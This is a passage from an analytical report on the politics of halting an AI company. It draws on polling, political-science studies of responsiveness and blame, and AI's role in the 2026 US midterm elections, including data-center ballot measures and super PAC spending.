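The parties moved apart, slowly at first. In early April, 81% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans feared that states would reopen too quickly. On 17 April Trump called on his supporters to "liberate" three states with Democratic governors. By early May the figures were 87% and 47%, so the gap had grown from 30 points to 40. But nearly half of Republicans still feared reopening too quickly, even after Trump had attacked the restrictions and millions of people had lost their jobs.

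One reason may be that Congress paid for much of the damage. In late March the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief law that sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Economists later estimated that most eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned.

People also had good reason to blame the virus for their losses. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone data to compare visits to businesses on either side of the boundaries between places with and without stay-at-home orders. Visits had fallen by 60%, but the orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of that, because most customers had stayed away by choice. Most of the fall in share prices also came before the first state ordered its residents to stay at home. Covid-19 therefore shows that people can put up with a restriction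 *during* an economic disaster, but it is weaker evidence that they would put up with one that caused the disaster.

Governors relaxed the rules sooner than most people wanted. Every state had begun to reopen by late May, while about two-thirds of the public was worried about reopening too fast. Strict rules do not seem to have hurt governors much with voters. All nine governors who ran for re-election that November won, including Democrats in Washington and North Carolina who had imposed long restrictions, but also Republicans who had imposed lighter ones.

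Americans' approval of COVID-19 restrictions lasted surprisingly well. In a Pew survey published in February 2025, 44% said the country had had about the right amount of restrictions, 18% said there should have been more, and 38% said fewer.

### Thermostatic opinion

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, set out the standard account of thermostatic opinion. People want a certain level of a policy, and the government supplies some level of it. Polls usually measure the difference between the two, because they ask whether the government should do more or less:

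R = P\* − P

Here P\* is the level the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for more. The change in R is therefore the change in P\* minus the change in P. If the government supplies more and preferences stay the same, R falls, much as a heater switches off once a room is warm enough.

Wlezien tested this on American opinion about federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the share of people who said the government was spending too little minus the share who said it was spending too much. Nobody can observe P\* directly, so for defense he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. Each 1% rise in the defense budget, after inflation, lowered R by 2.7 points. When neither the budget nor feeling about the Soviet Union changed, R rose by about 11.5 points a year, so budget growth of roughly 4.3% a year (11.5 divided by 2.7) would have held it steady.

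The defense result rests on only 15 years of data, though it barely changed when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. The effect was far weaker for social programs. A 1% rise in total social spending lowered R by 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to the budgets of individual programs. Wlezien attributes this to people hearing much less about them. Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, likewise found that the public's response depended on how salient the issue was.

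A halt would be big news, so the public would probably notice it as readily as a change in the defense budget. Suppose that, on an invented strictness scale from 0 to 10, the public wants AI policy at 6 and current policy is at 3. R, the difference, is then 3. A halt that raised strictness to 5 would reduce R to 1, and a halt that raised it to 8 would reduce R to −2, meaning the typical voter would want looser rules. The public's preferred level would still be 6 in both cases.

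Suppose the milder halt also caused layoffs, which lowered the public's preferred level from 6 to 4. R would fall from 3 to −1. Half of that fall would come from satisfied demand and half from regret, but pollsters could not separate the two by asking whether the government should do more to regulate AI. The firm's allies would call the whole drop a backlash. To check this, pollsters would have to ask whether the halt had been the right decision, as they did about the nuclear exit in the German surveys.

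Wlezien's thermostatic model explains little of what happened to support for the TikTok ban or the nuclear exit. In both cases pollsters asked about a specific decision, and TikTok was still freely available when support for banning it fell to 38%. The model is more useful for Covid-19. As states loosened restrictions, the share of people who thought states were moving too quickly should have risen noticeably if people still wanted the same level of restriction. It rose by only 3 points between April and August. By Wlezien's equation, the level of restriction people wanted must have been falling too, which fits the weakening support for stay-at-home orders.

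The thermostat may also not work for AI. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, argues that most people do not follow policy and instead infer its direction from the president's party. On this account, the thermostat works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides, and their positions on AI are still unsettled. If a Republican president ordered a halt, people who assume that Republicans deregulate might be slow to notice that policy had become stricter. Heavy news coverage would help to correct them, since television and newspapers give a good signal of where policy is heading, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022).

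### What seems to hold support up

The three cases suggest four conditions that may help public support last. The table shows how far each case met them and how halting one AI firm would compare.

| Condition | TikTok ban | Nuclear exit | Covid-19, spring 2020 | AI halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger | Hardly any | Strong in 2011, then fading | Thousands of deaths a week | Only if an incident came first |
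| Shared and compensated losses | No | Shared, with relief that most people found inadequate | Widely shared, with large payments | Some concentrated, some shared, mostly uncompensated |
| Stated end | None, but a sale would prevent the ban | None | Yes, though officials kept moving it | Possible |
| Agreement among party leaders | Until March 2024 | Until the energy crisis | For about a month | Unlikely |

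**Visible danger** is the factor with the best evidence. Support for the TikTok ban and the nuclear exit was highest just after the danger had been in the news, and it fell in quiet years when the restrictions hardly burdened people. In SINUS-Institut's 2026 survey, 71% of Germans had little or no worry about a serious nuclear accident in Europe, even though 59% thought the war in Ukraine had made one more likely.

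A halt compares worst on this condition because, if it works, the public never sees the danger. Voters seldom reward officials for preventing disasters. An official could partly offset this by publishing the test results that led to the order, since a lack of evidence was a major reason people opposed the TikTok ban. The results would help more if they showed something anyone could understand, such as the model breaking into a hospital's computers.

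A halt that followed a real AI disaster would start with much stronger public support. After Fukushima, Germany's nuclear exit kept majority support for at least ten years. Even if opinion on AI shifted several times faster, a halt of a few months could be over before memory of the disaster faded.

The effect of **compensation** is harder to judge, because Covid-19 combined the most generous payments with the most obvious danger, and either could have kept support up. Germany's experience suggests that relief has to be large to win much gratitude. In Infratest dimap's *ARD-DeutschlandTrend April 2023* (2023), 68% of Germans were dissatisfied with the government's response to rising prices. By then the winter had passed without gas shortages, and satisfaction with the handling of energy supply had risen by 16 points in six months, to 43%.

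After an AI halt, the government could afford to support the relatively few construction workers who lost their jobs, but it is unlikely to compensate people for a fall in their retirement accounts. The stock market crash of 2020 did not turn Americans against the Covid-19 restrictions, but share prices were back at a record by August, and people could easily blame the virus. If share prices fell after a halt, people would probably blame the person who signed the order.

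The case for **a stated end** is the weakest of the four. Only the Covid-19 restrictions had end dates, and officials moved them repeatedly. The White House extended its "15 days to slow the spread" to a month and a half, and support in the polls did not collapse. But the 32% of Germans who wanted a short extension for the reactors show that timing matters to people who accept the goal. An end date would probably help a halt for a different reason, by letting investors know how much they stood to lose.

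Agreement among party leaders seems to help sustain public support once people have a reason to reconsider. German voters split along party lines after their leaders did, and the partisan gap over Covid-19 widened after Trump attacked the restrictions. But agreement alone is not enough, because support for the TikTok ban fell 12 points while leading figures in both parties still backed tough action.

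An AI halt would probably begin without agreement between the parties. A Democratic official who ordered one could expect Trump's opposition from the first day. Trump might fare better if he ordered it, because many Republicans would follow him and Democrats, most of whom think AI is developing too fast, would find it awkward to object.

### How far to trust three cases

Three cases are too few to show how much each of the four conditions matters. The Covid-19 restrictions came closest to meeting all four and kept majority support, but the reason could be any one of the conditions or something else. For example, people were afraid of dying, and few other restrictions have support based on that fear.

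None of these cases is a clean test of the original claim either, because none involved a restriction that clearly caused large losses by itself. TikTok's users lost access for half a day, Germany's energy bills rose because of a war, and most of the economic damage in 2020 would have happened without the stay-at-home orders. The cases do show that support can fade without any losses and can survive enormous ones, so a collapse in support is not automatic. Any prediction of how voters would react to a halt that cut their savings by a tenth is still a guess.

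The choice of cases also affects the answer. Writers remember the TikTok ban and the nuclear exit partly because public opinion turned against them. Road pricing is a more hopeful case. In Stockholm, only about a third of residents supported a congestion charge shortly before a trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid from the first day but also saw traffic clear, and that September a narrow majority voted to keep the charge.

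## Whether elected officials act on majority opinion

Public support makes a halt more likely only if officials respond to it. Political scientists have tested how closely the American government follows public opinion by comparing old polls with later policies. The best-known of these studies concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Later work has seriously weakened that conclusion. The same data also show that even very large majorities usually don't get the policy changes they favor, and that result still holds.

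### Average citizens, affluent citizens and organized groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked Americans whether they favored a particular change in federal policy. Researchers checked whether each change happened within four years. Gilens and Page estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income range and among people at the 90th percentile, whose household income was about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

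They then estimated the influence of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups, first separately and then with the other two held constant. The scores have no everyday unit, so they are useful only for comparison. In the table, low support means one in five affluent people favored the change, or five powerful groups strongly opposed it and none favored it. High support means four in five affluent people favored it, or interest groups were strongly in favor.

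| | Influence measured alone | Influence with the others held constant | Chance of change, low support | Chance of change, high support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% | 47% |

Average citizens seemed influential until Gilens and Page added affluent citizens and organized interest groups to their model. Average citizens still often get what they want, because affluent people tend to want the same things, which the paper calls "democracy by coincidence".

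Simpler counts from the same data show that policy is hard to change. Narrow majorities in favor of a change got it about 30% of the time, and majorities of 80% got it about 43% of the time. Even when affluent people and interest groups both strongly favored a change, it happened only about 56% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this to the many opportunities American institutions give people to block a new policy.

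### Why the near-zero result is doubtful

If middle-income and affluent Americans usually agree, it is hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 policies in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only they favored and 26% of those that only the middle favored.

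The overlap also makes the statistics unreliable. Bashir (2015) created artificial data in which average citizens had a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, Gilens and Page's method still produced an estimate of essentially zero for average citizens.

The newest challenge comes from Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University who is also affiliated with the polling company Verasight. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) examines Gilens's earlier work, which covered only policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. Policies that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support. Because of how Gilens had selected them, they also tended to have less support among the poor. Both among these policies and among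 those the poor liked more, policies with more support among the poor passed more often, but combining the two groups hid this pattern.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to rich and poor, Gilens's method gave the poor an influence of −0.01 and the rich 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens had found in the real data.

The 2014 study used a different method, but Enns argues that its result depends on an estimate of polling error that is probably too high. He thinks it is impossible to tell from these data which income group the government follows. When he treated the public as a single group, the public had at least as much influence as business groups (3.11 versus 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance).

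Neither side's research shows much about billionaires, because two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to count as "affluent" in it. Enns agreed when the statistician Andrew Gelman made this point to him in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026) and added that political influence must surely rise a lot between the 90th income percentile and the very top.

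An official considering a halt therefore has little reason to think public opinion has no effect. It is more worrying that popular changes often fail, but many of those changes needed an act of Congress. An official who already has the legal power can order a halt without Congress, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. The obstacles that stop popular bills might then protect the halt, because Congress would need to pass a law to undo it, possibly over a veto. The firm could still challenge the halt in court.

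### When business wins

Disagreement between voters and firms probably matters more for a halt than disagreement between average and affluent citizens. In Gilens and Page's estimates, business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups (0.43 compared with 0.24), mainly because more of them took part in each dispute. Interest groups also put much of their effort into blocking change. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a side, most of the groups involved opposed 55% and favored 36%.

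These figures cover the positions that groups took openly. They largely miss structural power, which can influence officials without any lobbying. For example, a president might drop the idea of a halt for fear of how the stock market would react, and researchers might then have no proposal to count.

Structural power is difficult to test for the same reason, and it can seem to explain too much. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that earlier scholars struggled to explain why business often loses if governments depend so heavily on it. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* (2016) describes critics, from the pluralist David Vogel onward, who objected to explanations based on economic structure alone. Several recent writers argue that the outcome also depends on who is negotiating and what they believe about the economy.

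Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, treats the dependence as mutual. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), he discusses Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government put punishing taxes on foreign banks while making deals with German carmakers. Both were large foreign investors, but the country's growth depended on the carmakers. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke found something similar in the bank rescues of 2008. HSBC could refuse the British government's terms because it earned most of its profits outside Britain, whereas healthy American banks had to accept the US government's terms because they depended on the American market.

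By this reasoning, a leading AI firm is powerful if its government has no substitute for it, and weak if the firm cannot leave the country. An American firm that depends on American customers, data centers and chips would find it hard to leave. The government could also turn to the firm's competitors, though it might hesitate if its own agencies used the halted model.

Those competitors might not defend the firm either. Culpepper describes how Britain's large banks stopped cooperating once it was clear the government would impose tough reforms, because each had its own business to protect. Competitors of a halted AI firm could gain its customers. They might still object if they expected to be halted next, so an official could divide the industry by explaining what the halted firm had done that the others had not.

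### Quiet and loud issues

Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that business loses influence over an issue as voters come to care about it. When few people are watching, officials defer to firms' expertise and settle the rules in committees that company managers may sit on. They may lose votes if they defer to firms on an issue that voters are following.

Attention to an issue gives the public a chance of prevailing over business groups but does not guarantee it. Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they defeated an inheritance tax after presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies, a message the press picked up. An AI firm facing a halt could similarly argue that the halt threatens retirement accounts.

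The American response to the 2008 financial crisis shows both sides of Culpepper's argument. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), an interview with Culpepper and the Harvard political scientist Taeku Lee, Culpepper recalls how Senator Carl Levin obtained millions of Goldman Sachs emails. Some showed staff disparaging an investment the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, but they stopped within days of Levin's 2010 hearing because none of them wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television. In 2018, when far fewer people were paying attention, Congress exempted a group of smaller banks from some of the rules. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

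A halt would draw public attention on the day an official ordered it, which would help the official. The terms for lifting it would draw much less. Someone would have to decide which tests the model must pass, who would run them and what score was good enough, and the firm whose model was halted would know more about this than almost anyone else. The firm could lose the public argument over the halt and still get it lifted on easy terms.

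### What officials think voters want

Even officials who want to follow public opinion can misjudge it. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error.

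In an earlier working paper, Broockman and Skovron (2013) estimated that conservative politicians misjudged support for policies among their constituents by more than 20 percentage points on average. A politician with an error that large could represent a district where 60% favored a liberal policy and believe that fewer than 40% did. According to Good Authority, a follow-up survey found no sign that campaigns or elections corrected these errors.

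Congressional aides also misjudge public opinion. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior aides in 2016, asking them to estimate their constituents' support for five policies, including a higher minimum wage and limits on carbon dioxide. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views of public opinion. The survey reached only 91 offices, or about one in six, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, and those offices may not be typical.

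The aides' errors result partly from whom they talk to. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices seek out the opinions of people they consider stakeholders, in addition to hearing from constituents who write in. On AI, an office that called the stakeholders it knew best could easily hear from a cloud company and a chamber of commerce before it heard from anyone worried about the technology.

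It is less clear that officials underestimate support for slowing AI. The known errors mostly concern issues on which left and right have long disagreed, and AI has only recently begun to divide the parties. Officials could also overestimate how far the public agrees with them. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Alexander Furnas, who found that unelected officials, lobbyists and media figures all make this mistake. An appointed regulator might therefore overestimate support for a halt if they were alarmed about AI and underestimate it if they were relaxed.

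### Telling officials what voters want

If officials act against majority opinion mainly because they don't know what it is, showing them accurate polls should change how they act. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008, before a special legislative session on the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

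Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 state legislators an online dashboard showing public opinion in their districts. Despite repeated invitations, only 11% looked at it. Those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain this. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator a result about a decision that was days away, on which many had probably not taken a public position. Kalla and Porter's dashboard covered familiar national issues, and legislators had to open it themselves. Butler and Nickerson also measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured beliefs, and a legislator could vote more cautiously after seeing a poll without remembering the number. New Mexico's legislators were unpaid and had few staff, so a free survey of their district was probably more useful to them than to a member of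 Congress.

Like the New Mexico case, a proposed halt would be a new, specific and urgent question, and officials would have had little time to commit to a position. Polls about the halt itself might therefore influence them, especially polls from their own states. General findings that AI is moving "too fast" are easy to ignore, like the dashboard. A president has his own pollsters, so an outside poll would probably matter more to governors and members of Congress deciding whether to back the order.

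### Nine in ten for background checks

The Senate vote on gun background checks on 17 April 2013 is the best-known recent example of a proposal failing despite support from a huge majority of the public. Four months earlier, a gunman had killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported checks on all buyers. The proposal got 54 votes to 46, six short of the 60 it needed.

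The 60-vote rule is the simplest explanation, because a majority of senators voted for the proposal. But the rule does not explain why 45 senators opposed something so popular. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, also voted no, but he supported the proposal and voted that way so that he could bring it back later.

Some of the support was weaker than it looked. A week after the vote, Gallup asked whether the Senate should have passed the measure, and only 65% said yes, while 29% said no. People who had liked the idea of background checks were now judging a particular bill that one party had mostly supported and the other had mostly opposed. Expanded checks later went to a popular vote in three states. They won 59% in Washington in 2014 and just over 50% in Nevada in 2016, and lost in Maine that year with 48%. Those campaigns involved different laws and heavy advertising, but the gap of 30 to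 40 points between the earlier polls and these results is too large to dismiss.

Opponents also cared more. In early 2013, Pew found that 23% of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group involved in gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. Colorado passed universal background checks and a limit on the size of ammunition magazines that March. In September, voters in two districts recalled Democratic state senators who had supported the new laws. Turnout was low, so opponents needed relatively few votes to remove them.

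The National Rifle Association, the largest gun-rights group, campaigned hard against the Senate proposal. Gilens and Page found that gun owners' groups tend to take positions at odds with average opinion, so the proposal's defeat looks like a victory for an organized interest. But much of the association's power came from members who voted on the issue, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs.

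Misperception may have contributed too. MR Online notes that background checks were one of the five policies in the 2016 survey of congressional aides. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes wrote in the New York Times that 92% of the aides had underestimated local support for checks. But senators in 2013 almost certainly knew about the national polls. They may have doubted that many supporters would vote on the issue, and what happened in Colorado and Maine suggests they had some reason to.

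Intensity and soft support together best explain the opposition, and the 60-vote rule allowed that opposition to defeat the measure. Voting no still carried some risk. The approval rating of Senator Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire fell after she opposed the measure, and she lost her seat by about 1,000 votes in 2016, though a margin that small could have had many causes.

Support for slowing AI starts well below 90%, so losing a similar share of soft supporters would leave a halt without a majority. But an official could order a halt without the support of 60 senators. It is also uncertain whether a halt would face opponents as committed as gun owners. Many people use AI every week, but few have organized their politics around it. The firm's investors and employees would intensely oppose a halt, and they are far fewer than gun owners but much richer.

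### Avoiding blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A policy can therefore do more good than harm and still hurt the politician who adopts it. For example, if a $100 loss angers one voter as much as a $200 gain pleases another, a policy that takes $100 from some people and gives $150 to as many others will anger the first group more than it pleases the second.

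Voters might never see the benefit of a halt. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied a milder version of this problem in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) by comparing federal disaster spending with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

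A halt ordered before anything had gone wrong would resemble preparedness spending, and it would also cause losses of its own. If an official ordered the same halt the day after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, voters would probably see it as a response to the disaster, much like relief spending. Officials therefore have a political reason to wait for the first disaster, even when waiting is far worse for everyone else.

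The comparison may be too pessimistic. Few voters know how much their county received for flood defenses, so they have little opportunity to reward officials for the spending. Voters would hear about a halt, and the official who ordered it could explain what it was meant to prevent. They might still not believe the explanation, but evidence could persuade some of them.

Weaver also described ways in which politicians protect themselves, and several would suit a halt:

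- *Passing the buck*: the official leaves the decision to an agency or a panel of technical experts.
- *Circling the wagons*: leaders of both parties announce the order together, so that neither can use it against the other.
- *Tying one's own hands*: a law passed in advance requires a halt whenever a model fails a stated test.

A law that requires a halt when a model fails a test is probably the most useful of these, because legislators could vote for it before anyone knew which firm it would hurt. If a model failed, officials could say that the law left them no choice, as Germany's ministers did when they closed the last nuclear reactors. But the test might miss the danger that actually appeared, and an official who then wanted to halt the model could not say that the law required it.

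### Blame for doing nothing

An official who refuses to order a halt also takes a risk, because a disaster could follow. Current polls may be a poor guide to how voters would react. The political scientist V. O. Key thought politicians should fear latent opinion, which may not show up in polls until something goes wrong. Gilens and Page doubt that latent opinion often differs much from what people already tell pollsters, but they allow for exceptions such as recessions and disastrous wars. A serious AI disaster would probably be another exception, and so would a halt that caused a recession.

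Voters seem to punish officials who refuse requests to act. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves studied severe weather and elections from 1970 to 2006. Presidents and governors lost some votes when storms did damage. But the effect was much larger when the president rejected a governor's request for federal disaster aid. In those cases, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

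A record of the warning can give an official more political reason to order a halt. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official would certainly lose 3 percentage points at the next election by ordering a halt, and would lose 15 if a disaster followed a public warning they had ignored. If the halt would prevent the disaster, ordering it is politically safer when the chance of a disaster before the election is above 20% (3 divided by 15). If nobody could prove that the official had been warned, they might lose only 5 points after a disaster, and the chance would have to be above 60%. The pattern would hold for any figures in which a documented warning increased the blame.

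Government testers who put their concerns in writing could therefore make a halt more likely without changing anyone's view of the danger. By the same reasoning, officials have a motive not to ask for such reports, or to keep them secret, and they have little reason to worry about a disaster that would probably come after they had left office.

Voters might not blame their leaders for a disaster, either. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% in the two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 the public learned that an intelligence briefing five weeks before the attacks had warned that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. Bush still won re-election that November. People often rally behind a leader when a foreign enemy attacks, but they might be less forgiving of a disaster caused by an American company that the government had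 chosen not to stop.

Latent opinion can also turn against a firm before any disaster happens. Culpepper and Lee argue that corporate scandals have this effect because they reduce a complicated subject to a simple story of wrongdoing that everyone hears at once. Their evidence includes surveys of nearly 70,000 people, with experiments in which respondents who read real news stories about scandals became more supportive of regulating companies. Lee told Grossmann that the pattern held across industries and countries.

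Lee had expected stories about individual victims to be especially persuasive, but they worked no better than plain accounts of what the company had done. That is encouraging for an official who orders a halt before a disaster, when there are no victims' stories to tell. Internal emails showing that an AI company knew its model was dangerous and planned to release it anyway might build as much public support as such stories would.

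## AI in the 2026 American elections and in legislation

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections in which AI was a prominent campaign subject. Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them, but hardly any said they had chosen a candidate because of AI. Since 2024, legislators have voted several times to regulate AI companies, but apparently never to stop an AI company.

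### How much AI mattered to voters

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain and his colleagues found that 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and also put AI in their top two.

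About 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 divided by 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 divided by 73). Given rounding, the two groups may not differ. Someone can call extinction likely and still think it is decades away, or doubt that any politician could prevent it, so convincing more people that AI is deadly might not produce more voters who would reward an official for ordering a halt. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make people care about the issue.

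AI's salience looked even lower after the election, when only 1% of voters in a survey by the Republican firm Cygnal said that AI had driven their vote. AI did not necessarily lose importance between June and November, because voters can more easily name it as one of their top two issues than as what drove their vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including health care and immigration.

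The 1% figure may understate AI's influence, because a voter who blamed a data center for a higher electricity bill would probably have told a pollster that the cost of living drove their vote. But that voter wanted cheaper electricity, and halting an AI firm in another state would be unlikely to provide it.

Cygnal's respondents still named AI companies as a target for a crackdown. The two answers are consistent if people approve of a crackdown but don't care much whether it happens. In that case, an official who ordered a halt could expect little gratitude, and little protest at first.

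Many voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). Voters who want AI regulated have little reason to choose a candidate on that basis if both parties seem equally likely to regulate it, so the issue could become more important to voters if one party took a clear position.

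### Data centers on the ballot

Local ballot measures avoid the problem of salience, because voters don't have to weigh data centers against other issues. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot contests over data centers on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Passed |
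| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning, land use or terms that would have helped a project | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Twenty of these measures stopped some or all new data centers, at least temporarily. Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year.

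Opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 contests exaggerates how united Americans are. People organize ballot measures where a project has already angered them, and 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's national survey, 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Opponents made up 70% of those who took a side, which is enough to win in most places but would not produce that record if every community resembled the country. Many of the measures also didn't offer the option of a regulated data center, which a plurality preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice question.

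Still, the opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the Newsweek event Mills covered that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in these votes. Explaining the benefits of data centers did not help much. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal said that when he told focus groups the centers supported GPS navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those already worked fine.

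That reply shows why a vote against a data center is a poor guide to a vote on a halt. A resident who blocks a data center keeps every AI tool they already had, because the company can build somewhere else. They mostly give up tax revenue and jobs that their town never had, and they avoid a large building, its noise and perhaps a higher power bill. A local ban also directly addresses some of the concern about AI's environmental effects. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these effects in September, up from 41% a year earlier.

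A halt, by contrast, would take away things people already have, and they might never see the benefit. It would also leave local data centers running, since other firms could rent them. The ballot measures do show that voters will refuse AI investment when they think it will hurt them, even if developers promise jobs. This is mild evidence against the idea that the promise of growth always wins voters over.

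### The money spent on candidates

Two rival networks of super PACs supplied much of the AI money in the elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and one national standard. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Both support candidates from both parties. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

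The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores, a New York legislator, had co-written the state's main AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sataua puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while an account on the website of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, puts it at about $12 million.

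Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a win, but the result gives no sign that voters rejected AI regulation. The more than $8 million of hostile advertising that Bores faced because of his work on a state law may still have discouraged other legislators. However, that work also brought him an even larger sum in support, so his case is less discouraging for an official considering a halt than the hostile spending alone suggests.

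Leading the Future spent much less after that. By 26 October it had put $7.4 million into the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

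The groups' advertisements are another hint about how much AI matters to voters. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that ads from both networks largely avoided AI. Leading the Future had reason to avoid the subject because its position is unpopular. Public First's position is popular, but it mostly avoided AI too, presumably because it thought other issues would move more votes.

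### Which candidates won

Overall win rates are a poor measure of a super PAC's influence because a group can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its results in competitive races are a better measure of its influence.

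The table lists eight candidates in competitive races who had help from one of the two networks. It combines figures from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The vote shares come from counts the day after the election.

| Race | Candidate | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data-center group | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
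| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4–51.5 |
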